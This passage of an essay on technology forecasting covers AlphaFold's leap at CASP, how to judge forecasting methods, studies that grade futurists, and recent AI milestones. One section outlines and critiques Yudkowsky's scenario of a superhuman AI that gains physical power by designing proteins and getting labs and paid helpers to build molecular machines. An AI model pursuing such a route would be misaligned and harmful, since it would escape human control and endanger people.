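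The main score is called GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. If a prediction puts 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, then

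GDT_TS = (60 + 85 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4 = 85

A random shape scores between 20 and 30. At scores above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the atomic details are too, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' account of the 2018 round.

The organisers treated a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment because measured shapes contain errors too. In earlier rounds, even the best predictions for the easiest proteins levelled off at around 90. Many laboratories measure a protein by packing it into a crystal, where neighbouring molecules can push parts of it out of place. An assessor examined 105 amino acids where the best 2020 predictions differed from the measured structure, and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. For another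 protein, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did. These examples come from Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the account of the 2020 round.

Crystallographers were more cautious about the comparison. IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14* points out that details of a measured structure change with the temperature of the measurement, and that judging a structure's precision is a big topic in itself. A score of 90 therefore means that a prediction matches the measured shape to within about the experimental error, but it doesn't guarantee that every atom a chemist cares about is in the right place.

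### From stagnation to 92

The best team's median score across all proteins rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 by 2002 and then stayed flat for years, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Those medians include easy proteins, whose shapes a team could largely copy from known relatives. Progress on proteins with no known relatives also stopped for about ten years before 2012.

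Researchers got around this problem by using evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching change in the other more likely to survive. Researchers can therefore compare the same protein across many species, look for pairs that change together, and infer that they touch. These pairs narrow down the shapes the chain can take.

This idea dates from 1994, but for years only about 20% of the most confident predictions of distant contacts were right, even though the number of known sequences grew enormously. Part of the trouble was indirect links. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together even if they don't touch. Statistical methods could separate direct links from indirect ones by considering all the pairs at once. Accuracy began to improve in 2014 and reached 47% in 2016. In 2018 several teams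 treated the grid of possible pairs as an image and applied deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, and accuracy reached 70%.

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won. The first AlphaFold predicted the likely distances between pairs of amino acids, then adjusted the shape of the chain to match those distances as closely as possible. On the hardest proteins, the best score rose from around 40 in 2016 to just under 60 in 2018, according to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

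For 2020 DeepMind rebuilt the program. AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the related sequences, without first reducing them to statistics about pairs, and it produced three-dimensional coordinates itself. DeepMind could therefore train the whole program at once to improve the final shape. Its median score was 92.4 over all the proteins and 87.0 on the hardest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that another team did better on only four of the 96 targets. The other teams had improved too, and their best automatic, publicly testable systems roughly matched the 2018 winner.

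### How far ahead of the trend

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had built a competing program, compared the first AlphaFold with the earlier trend in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He judged that its gain on the hardest proteins was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. If we take the 2018 score as 58, AlphaFold gained 18 points, so the earlier average was about 10 points per round, or 5 a year. Counting both AlphaFold results as the leap gives

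Years ahead = (87 − 40) ÷ 5 − 4 = 5.4

If the trend instead includes 2018, it is steeper and the leap is only the last 29 points. The answer also depends on whether the trend includes the ten flat years before 2012.

| Start of the trend | Years ahead, with 2018 in the trend | Years ahead, with 2018 in the leap |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 2002 | 10 | 29 |

These figures are rough because they are based on straight-line trends and an assumption of no progress from 2002 to 2012, and they combine AlQuraishi's average scores with other sources' medians. AlQuraishi said to take his comparison with "a mountainful of salt". By AI Impacts' standard of more than ten years of progress, AlphaFold clearly counts as a leap only if the earlier trend includes the flat decade and leaves out 2018. It probably isn't a robust leap, because the faster trend that began after 2012 would have reached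 the same score within a few years.

The calculation may understate the achievement because it treats every point as equally hard to gain. AlQuraishi expected the final details to take much longer than the overall fold. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalled thinking in 2018 that most proteins would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years earlier than that.

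The contact predictions gave some warning. Their accuracy almost doubled between the 2014 and 2016 rounds, after many years with hardly any progress. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the next round, described "2 consecutive huge transformations" in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, before AlphaFold 2 existed. By 2018, a forecaster who knew that poor contact predictions were the bottleneck had good reason to stop basing forecasts on the flat decade.

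### Who predicted it

Few people made predictions that can be checked against the results, and AlQuraishi's is the best documented. In December 2018 he wrote that if the trend, including AlphaFold's result, continued, the average score on the hardest proteins might reach about 85 in four years, enough to call the overall fold solved. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" the trend would continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 passed that level in two years. When people later praised his foresight, he replied that he had "most certainly" not predicted it.

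*Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a personal blog post (automatic-ally, 2018), also extrapolated from AlQuraishi's figures and concluded that only about two more gains of the same size remained. At one gain per round, scores would have reached about 76 in 2020 and 94 in 2022. *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (KDnuggets, July 2019) also expected a score of 85 to take about four years. These forecasts were too slow by only one round. Simple extrapolation from the most recent results did better than the intuitions of people who had watched the field make little progress.

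The organisers made a different kind of forecast in 2008, when they added a contest for refining rough predictions. They assumed that programs working from data would hit a limit, and that only physical simulation of the forces between atoms could achieve the final gains in accuracy. AlQuraishi had been inclined to assume the same. AlphaFold 2 achieved those gains without such a simulation, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues conceded that the assumption appeared to be wrong. The organisers dropped the refinement contest before the next round.

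DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a date by which it expected to solve protein folding. After the 2018 round, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the Guardian that the company had not solved the problem and still had many ideas to try. He was right on both counts, but his statement ruled out very few outcomes.

DeepMind's *AlphaFold* quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". That probably describes the mood among biologists fairly, but it is weak evidence about their forecasts, because he was describing what people would have said if asked.

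### The argument from computational hardness

Some sceptics had a stronger reason for doubt than slow progress. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes, far too many to try one by one. In 1993, the year before he co-founded CASP, Moult and Ron Unger proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the cases get bigger, and most computer scientists think none exists.

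Levinthal knew that real proteins fold quickly, some within milliseconds, so they can't be trying every shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that a protein's energy falls progressively as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, testing every combination would take 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, trials. If each amino acid could settle separately, 300 trials would be enough. Real amino acids affect one another, but the size of the search still depends on the amount of local guidance, which Levinthal's count leaves out.

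The proof of NP-hardness is sound, but it concerns the hardest cases among all possible sequences. Most random chains of amino acids probably never settle into one stable shape. Evolution kept sequences that fold reliably, because an organism can't use a protein that takes too long to fold. A program can therefore fail on the hardest sequences and still predict the structures of nearly all the proteins found in living things.

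A predictor also only has to find a shape close to the real one, not solve the problem in the theorem, and it can learn from examples which shapes are likely. If a natural protein got stuck in a shape above its lowest energy, the right prediction would be that shape. As with Newcomb's law about flying machines, the mathematics was correct, but people applied it to cases it didn't cover.

Natural proteins proved that ordinary matter can fold quickly, but not that a computer could predict the result. Physical simulations advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps. That requires a lot of computation, but far fewer than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Before 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that researchers would soon find an efficient method, but not to claim that computational complexity theory ruled one out.

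### Yudkowsky's scenario

In his 2008 chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used protein folding to describe one way a superhuman AI might quickly gain power over the physical world. In his scenario, the AI solves protein folding well enough to design proteins for specific jobs. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the results. The proteins assemble into a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones.

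He offered this as an illustration of speed and gave no date. In 2022 he recalled critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and said he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2. He was right about the computing power. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which is not a general intelligence, in a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors.

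But predicting the shape of an existing protein is only part of the first step. The scenario also requires the reverse, designing a sequence that will do a chosen job, and then designing many such proteins that work together. Protein design has advanced a great deal. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on it, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold. Designers still make and test their candidates in a laboratory, because many fail. Nobody has built anything like the self-improving molecular factory in Yudkowsky's scenario.

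AlphaFold also depended on laboratory data collected over half a century, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI that needed few experiments. He could reply that a superintelligence would learn more from less data. AlphaFold provides no evidence either way, since it had the data. DeepMind's lead was also short. In 2021 Baker's group reported similar accuracy with its own program, which counts somewhat against any scenario in which one system keeps a decisive advantage.

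### What made the problem suitable

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured structures in a public database, along with far larger collections of sequences. It had one clear target, and a computer could score each attempt. AlQuraishi reports Hassabis saying that DeepMind likes problems with clear objectives and metrics, and observes that scientific problems hardly ever have them. DeepMind had already used deep learning to win at the board game Go. The data, the clear target and the earlier success at Go all supported the argument that a general method would also work on proteins.

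However, those conditions had existed for years without producing a leap. CASP ran for two decades with little progress in contact prediction, so a shared test was not enough. Predictions improved once researchers could apply better statistical methods, and later deep learning, to the data. The organisers suspect that coordination also helped DeepMind, since academic groups had more people and computing power in total but divided them among competing projects.

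AlQuraishi thinks the contest slowed progress. Teams kept their ideas secret until the results came out every two years, and he believes that in 2018 two academic groups, led by Jinbo Xu and Yang Zhang, together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold.

CASP's test was valuable because it compared predictions with laboratory measurements, without which experts could have missed AlphaFold's leap. During 2020 the CASP community predicted the shapes of ten coronavirus proteins that no laboratory had measured, then used various programs to estimate which predictions were best. When laboratories later measured two of the proteins, AlphaFold's predictions turned out to be by far the most accurate. Only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein.

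### Complexes, motion and drugs

CASP's 2020 score covered single proteins, but most proteins work in groups, or complexes. AlQuraishi predicted that extending the method to complexes would be easier than the original advance. CASP reported that the accuracy of the predicted surfaces where proteins meet almost doubled in 2022. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Zhang told Nature in *After AlphaFold*. So AlQuraishi's forecast has held up well, although complexes improved a round later than single proteins.

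The organisers' report on the 2024 round, published in 2025, gives more mixed results. Scores for single proteins had stopped rising because most were already about as high as experimental error allows. Scores for complexes still had room to improve. For RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when there was no related molecule of known structure to copy. Predictions of proteins that switch between several shapes were usually poor too.

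AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished shape without following the chain's movements on the way there, so it did not explain how a protein folds. In December 2020 AlQuraishi did not expect DeepMind to make comparable progress on that process in less than five years, because there was hardly any experimental data to learn from and no clear way to score predictions. The five years passed without such a leap. BioEmu, a Microsoft program published in *Science* in 2025, made progress on a related problem. It can generate thousands of a protein's possible shapes in an hour on one graphics processor, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, but it doesn't predict the order or speed of the changes between them.

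AlQuraishi also expected little short-term effect on drug development. A drug designer usually needs to know the shape of a protein with a small molecule attached, sometimes to within less than an ångström, but AlphaFold 2 predicted only the shape of the protein itself. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the protein and the molecule together. In that year's CASP, deep learning clearly beat older methods at this task but often fell short of laboratory accuracy.

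Even perfect structures would speed up only an early stage of drug development. Most of the cost comes later, when companies test whether a drug is safe and effective in people, and about nine in ten candidates that enter these trials fail. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. Any drug that enters trials then will normally need several years of testing before doctors can prescribe it.

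## Which arguments separated the correct calls from the failed ones

For most of the six technologies, forecasters were often right that something was possible but wrong about when it would be useful. Hassabis's slipping date for AI-designed drugs fits this pattern. The table compares the main claims.

| Forecaster | Argument | What the forecaster left out | Outcome on capability | Outcome on deployment |
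|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight: Newcomb, 1901–1908 | Weight grows faster than wing area | Speed and lighter engines | Wrong in 1903 | Right about commerce for a decade, wrong about war |
| Flight: Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Balance and steering are the last obstacle | Errors in the published wing data | Right within about two years | Airlines displaced liners only from the 1950s |
| Nuclear energy: Rutherford, 1933 | Firing protons at atoms wastes energy | Neutrons, which nuclei do not repel | Wrong by 1942 | Wrong by 1945 |
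| Nuclear energy: Szilard, 1933 | An element that multiplies neutrons will sustain a chain reaction | Which element does so | Right by 1942 | Right by 1945 |
| Nuclear energy: Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | A small mass of uranium-235 will explode | The true size of the critical mass | Right in 1945 | Right about the bomb, far too hopeful about the time needed |
| Fusion: Bhabha, 1955 | Control of a known reaction will take at most 20 years | How plasmas lose heat | 47 years late | No power for sale yet |
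| Translation: Dostert, 1954 | A machine has already translated sentences | Ambiguity in ordinary text | Wrong by decades | Wrong by decades |
| Translation: Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Translation takes knowledge that no program can hold | Programs that learn | Right for decades, then wrong | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Cars: Musk and several carmakers, 2013–2019 | Progress has been fast | Rare but dangerous situations | Wrong on dates | Wrong on dates, though Waymo was in 15 US cities by October 2026 |
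| Proteins: AlQuraishi, 2018 | Recent progress on a shared test may continue | How much a redesigned program would gain | Right, but two years too slow | Little early effect on drugs, as he expected |

The broad type of argument doesn't separate the correct calls from the failed ones. Newcomb used a scaling law to rule out aeroplanes, the Wrights used one to choose a method of control, and Frisch and Peierls used one to estimate the critical mass. Dostert had a working demonstration of machine translation and Langley had one of powered flight, but only powered flight arrived within the decade.

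### Six features and their exceptions

A mechanism with measurable quantities seems to help a forecast but does not guarantee that it is right. Frisch and Peierls and the Wrights both made good forecasts. Frisch and Peierls could write down the quantities that their bomb depended on, and only one was badly uncertain. The Wrights were in a similar position by the end of 1902, when they had measured lift for dozens of wing shapes. Fusion forecasts failed even though Lawson's threshold was at least as exact, because it included the confinement time, which nobody could calculate for a real machine.

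The measured quantity also has to drive the predicted outcome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams built a general law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The growth in coal output was real, but Adams had no mechanism connecting it to the speed of thought.

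Steady work can produce a leap when it crosses a threshold on the measure people care about and the first version that works is already far better than its rivals. The atomic bomb met both conditions. Fusion's threshold doesn't meet the first, because it concerns energy gain and not the price of electricity. The Wrights crossed a threshold that everyone cared about, but the first aeroplane could barely fly, so no leap in speed or distance followed.

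It also matters whether a bottleneck remains between the threshold and practical use. None remained for the atomic bomb, which the United States used in war three weeks after its first test, but several remain for laser fusion. People who named a remaining bottleneck often forecast well, as Chanute did with balance. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports a similar call about cars. In 2016 Allyn-Feuer wrote that cars able to drive themselves within a limited area would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, because of the many unusual situations they would meet. The paper counts this forecast as correct. That is fair as a reply to the carmakers, but Waymo opened a small public service with such cars in October 2020.

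Brooks's forecast about taxis is the counterexample. He correctly predicted that cars would keep getting stuck, but companies worked around this by hiring people to advise the cars remotely.

A long list of bottlenecks can also mislead by making the odds look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They assigned probabilities between 16% and 95% to ten necessary steps, multiplied them and got 0.4%. They admit that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds". Multiplying is valid only if every step is unavoidable and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

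Chanute's ten difficulties show what can go wrong. Suppose that in 1894 someone had given each of them an even chance of being solved within ten years, and had treated them as independent:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The Wrights flew nine years later. The ten difficulties were not independent, because the brothers' tables helped them design both the wings and the propellers. They also avoided the problem of building a machine that balances itself, because the pilot could correct the balance.

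Cheap, fast feedback helped the Wrights, who could test a wing shape indoors without building a glider. It also helped the protein researchers, while carmakers had to wait for rare events on real roads. Yet the protein researchers also had fast scoring during their years of stagnation. Feedback helps people choose between ideas faster, but someone still has to come up with a good idea. The builders of the atomic bomb could not try a small version first, yet their first full test succeeded.

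Existence proofs were good at predicting what was possible. Birds fly, the Sun runs on fusion and people translate, and engineers eventually built machines that do each of these things. But existence proofs didn't help predict when. The atomic bomb was built only twelve years after 1933, when nobody knew of a natural chain reaction driven by neutrons. In 1955, scientists already knew that the Sun runs on fusion, but it took another 67 years for a controlled fusion experiment to achieve a gain above 1.

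Finally, an impossibility argument may cover only the designs its author knows. Newcomb's, Rutherford's and Bar-Hillel's arguments all had this flaw, as did the theory that seemed to rule out high-temperature superconductors. A forecaster can check for it by asking which designs the argument rules out and whether anyone has shown that there are no others. Even a narrow argument can give a good forecast. Bar-Hillel's accurately described the limits of translation programs for decades, and the physicists who argued in early 1940 that a natural uranium bomb would fail were right.

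### Whether, how suddenly and when

Of these features, an existence proof or a gap in an impossibility proof helps forecasters judge whether people can ever achieve the predicted advance. A threshold helps them judge whether progress will come as a leap, and the leap's size depends on how far the new technology starts above the old one. Measurable quantities, remaining bottlenecks, the speed of feedback and money mainly help them estimate the date.

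All of this is easier to see afterwards. Suppose a forecaster in January 1940, two months before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum, had to judge the claim that a uranium bomb would soon outdo every other explosive. Suppose the same person later had to judge Bhabha's forecast about fusion in August 1955. With only the knowledge of the time, the six features would have looked roughly like this:

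| Feature | Uranium bomb, January 1940 | Fusion power, August 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantities | Neutrons per fission roughly known, critical mass unknown | Energy of the reaction known, heat losses unknown |
| Threshold on the measure people care about | Yes | Partly: a gain in energy, but not cheap electricity |
| No remaining bottleneck | No: natural uranium absorbs too many neutrons | No: nobody had held a hot enough plasma for long enough |
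| Cheap, fast feedback | For neutron counts, but not for a bomb | For small machines, but not for a reactor |
| Existence proof | None | The Sun and the hydrogen bomb |
| Impossibility argument | A strong one, covering only natural uranium | None |

The bomb arrived in five and a half years, while fusion missed its 20-year deadline by 47 years, even though fusion looks like the safer prediction on this evidence.

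The biggest difference between the columns is that a government at war was about to spend heavily on getting around the uranium bottleneck, which the forecaster could not have known. In January 1940, the difficulty of separating uranium-235 looked like a good reason to expect a long delay, even though we now remember the bomb as having faced no obstacle between its threshold and its use.

A forecaster comparing the atomic bomb with fusion power could have done better by asking which unknown mattered most for each and how soon someone could measure it. For the bomb it was the critical mass of uranium-235, which physicists could work out from a small separated sample. For fusion it was how well a reactor-sized plasma would hold its heat, and nobody could be sure of that without building machines close to that size. The answers would have favoured the bomb. But this question is easy to pick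 when both outcomes are already known, so it needs testing on other cases before anyone relies on it.

The same caution applies to all six features. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and the ten claims in the first table cover at most ten of them, so many other rules would fit the results equally well. The cases are also famous, often because they ended in a surprise. Anyone who now decides that a bottleneck "remained" in 1955 already knows that the deadline was missed.

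### What larger samples add

Several researchers have scored forecasts in bulk, which reduces the bias towards famous cases. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes one such study, which Carie Mullins prepared in 2012 for the US Defense Department. The department wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later events. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than longer ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess.

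*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The paper is not independent support for the 2012 study, because Mullins co-authored it and it grew out of an earlier stage of the same project, with about 300 forecasts.

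That division matches much of the history of flight and fusion, but the follow-up study of 2018 points the other way. Mullins looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from technology to population. Under the study's 30% allowance for dates, 152 of 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The results for the five main methods, after the removal of 12 outliers, were:

| Method | Succeeded | Event happened at all |
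|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 78 (49%) | 52 of 78 (67%) |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 36 (42%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Models | 41 of 107 (38%) | 63 of 107 (59%) |
| Scenarios | 40 of 128 (31%) | 64 of 128 (50%) |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 (17%) | 19 of 58 (33%) |

Experts come last in the table's final column, which measures how well each method predicted whether something would happen. This may have little to do with experts in general, since nearly all of their forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. Success rates also varied widely among documents that shared a method. The three that used quantitative trends had rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

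The data don't support Mullins's conclusion that expert opinion, like every other method, beat an uninformed guess. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, and guessing would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but failing to show this isn't evidence that the method was better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* also doubts the model of guessing and warns against drawing major conclusions from the study, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned. It adds that nobody assigned forecasting methods at random, so a method's score may reflect the people who used it or the questions they chose.

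The 2018 study also found that success rates did not decline for longer-range forecasts. They were 34% for ten-year forecasts, about 34% for 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The scoring rule surely explains part of this. A 30% allowance on either side gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a 30-year forecast an 18-year window, so the longer forecast can miss by three times as much and still succeed.

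The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics, might offer better evidence on how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, accuracy fell towards chance but did not reach it, although people often cite his work as showing that forecasts are no better than chance after five years. The decline was also smaller than Open Philanthropy's researcher had assumed.

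Accuracy varied with a forecast's subject as well as with how far ahead it looked. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots, though their data could not explain why. One plausible reason is that computer chips improved along a steady, well-measured trend. But a field's good average does little to make a single forecast reliable, as the carmakers discovered.

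Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, judged the overall accuracy of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 to be "quite high". One of their measures was the average accuracy that experts assigned to the statements. This average can give partial credit, so it isn't comparable with Mullins's all-or-nothing rule.

Predictions about AI itself are harder to score. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Many of the dates were still in the future, so the collection is better evidence of forecasters' habits than of their accuracy. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) cites a later paper by Armstrong and colleagues as finding that predictions about AI based on a model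 generally do better than those based on intuition. That paper examined only five famous predictions, so it has the same weakness as the six cases here.

### Why graders disagree about futurists

Dan Luu and Holden Karnofsky reviewed the records of well-known futurists and came to opposite conclusions. Luu judged the records poor. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and graded predictions strictly as written. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%.

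Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* examines predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein that looked at least 30 years ahead. His contractor, Arb Research, searched 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time, which Karnofsky considers "fine" for casual guesses.

| Who scored whom | Predictions | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
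|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins, 16 reports | 435 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length, or within a stated range | 35% |
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Kahn and Wiener | 100 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Arb Research, three science fiction writers | Hundreds | Clearly right, with near misses left out | About 35% to 50% |
| Luu, Kurzweil | 59 | Right as written | 7% |
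| Admirers, Kurzweil | 147 | Right, or off by a year or two | 86% |

The results differ partly because Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, while Luu counted them as misses. If a writer made 100 predictions, with 40 clearly right, 40 clearly wrong and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's rule would give 40 out of 80, or 50%, and Luu's would give 40%. Counting the near misses as correct would give 60%.

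Luu's scores depend heavily on the marking rule. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, and Luu gives them 4.5 out of 9 as written. If Yegge only had to be right about the general direction, Luu would give them between 7 and 8.

Graders also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb sometimes marked statements that something "may well" happen as clearly right, but Luu would not score them because nothing could prove them wrong. Some predictions need so much interpretation that careful readers will disagree about what they mean. One grader marked a 1949 prediction by Heinlein about space travel as wrong, assuming he meant mass travel, but another reader thought he probably didn't.

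Luu disputes Karnofsky's reading of how Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 turned out. Volunteers rated 105 of the predictions on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). According to Luu, Karnofsky's reading depends on a figure of 12% true, which comes from pooling all the individual ratings. But volunteers chose which predictions to skip, so predictions with more ratings count for more in that figure. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true".

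Luu is right to reject the pooled figure, but the averages have their own flaw, since nobody can rate a prediction better than 1. If three volunteers rate it true and one rates it false, the average is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2

which means "weakly true", even though three-quarters of the raters had no doubts.

The hardest thing to agree on is how difficult a prediction was. Arb graded difficulty on a scale from what was already generally known to what no trend suggested, and Karnofsky was impressed because many of Asimov's correct predictions were far from obvious. Luu argues that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants by 2019. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Someone who followed that strategy would have an excellent record but would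 not have predicted the atomic bomb.

Karnofsky wants to know whether long-range forecasts deserve any attention, and a 50% hit rate on hard questions is enough for that, whereas Luu wants to know which methods work, so he tries not to reward vagueness or luck. Luu's strictness is the better policy for claims about leaps, because a forecaster who predicts a sudden jump and gets slow progress in the same direction has been wrong about the main point. A commenter in *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* would evaluate records quite differently from Luu.

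Luu thinks the better forecasters understood their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes, while the worst applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. He admits that he chose the better forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well. Expertise was not enough in the six cases, since nobody in 1933 knew more about the atomic nucleus than Rutherford.

### Clarke's two failures

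In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke argued that experts wrongly call things impossible through either a failure of nerve or a failure of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke put Newcomb in this group, and the engine weights that Chanute had published in 1894 support that classification. In a failure of imagination, the vital fact is still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't allow for the possibility that it exists. Clarke's examples included Rutherford, who did not foresee a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start.

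Bar-Hillel's error is harder to classify. He didn't foresee the methods that eventually worked, which looks like a failure of imagination. But he had named learning programs, which were part of the answer, as a possible route before he dismissed them.

Both of the failures Clarke named are errors of pessimism. He did not name the opposite error, in which a forecaster expects success but meets an unknown obstacle. In the six cases, fusion researchers did not foresee how badly plasmas would leak heat, Nuckolls far underestimated the laser energy he needed, Dostert underrated ambiguity, and the carmakers underrated rare events. The cases also include unforeseen routes to success, such as fission, translation programs that learn from examples, and remote helpers for taxis. On this rough count, unforeseen obstacles are at least as common as unforeseen routes.

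The bulk studies can compare the two only for events that have happened. Among those events, the two seem balanced. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. In the 2018 study, only 236 of 423 forecasts could be compared, and counting any overdue events among the rest would shift the balance towards obstacles. In the expert forecasts, for example, the events that happened came about six years earlier than predicted, on average, but two-thirds of the events had not happened.

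*Futurism's Track Record* reports a similar split, based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey. Respectable opinion in any period almost always underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists judge feasibility much better, provided they respect known physics, but they are often too optimistic about dates. Clarke's two failures are therefore useful for checking claims that a technology will never work, but they don't help estimate when it will arrive.

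## Predicted jumps in AI progress and what happened

In the 2020s, AI's test results mostly came years earlier than forecasters expected, whereas fusion forecasters had expected progress too soon. Some earlier AI milestones came through steady progress, and others were surprises. Chess programs' ratings rose so regularly from 1984 to 2018 that the most notable jump, in 2008, was only about four years ahead of the trend.

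Image recognition has a shorter record. In the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. A neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012. On a straight line through the two earlier results,

Years ahead = (25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 ≈ 2.9

Two results are weak evidence of a trend, but the ImageNet error rate kept falling, to below 4% by 2015, so AlexNet's result looks more like the start of faster progress than a single jump.

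The board game Go was more of a surprise. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, told Wired that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a head start. He was guessing, and said he didn't like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. DeepMind put far more people and computing power into Go than earlier programmers had.

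### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

A dispute about takeoff led to one of the few AI forecasts with clear odds and terms. In November 2021, Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden jump, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, looked for an event on which their odds differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest of six problems for school students.

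*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet on whether an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within the human time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He thought gold was more likely because it depends partly on luck, and an AI would have four chances to get a set of problems that suited it.

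In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Olympiad officials certified Google's result, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Christiano conceded on gold, though he had been right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

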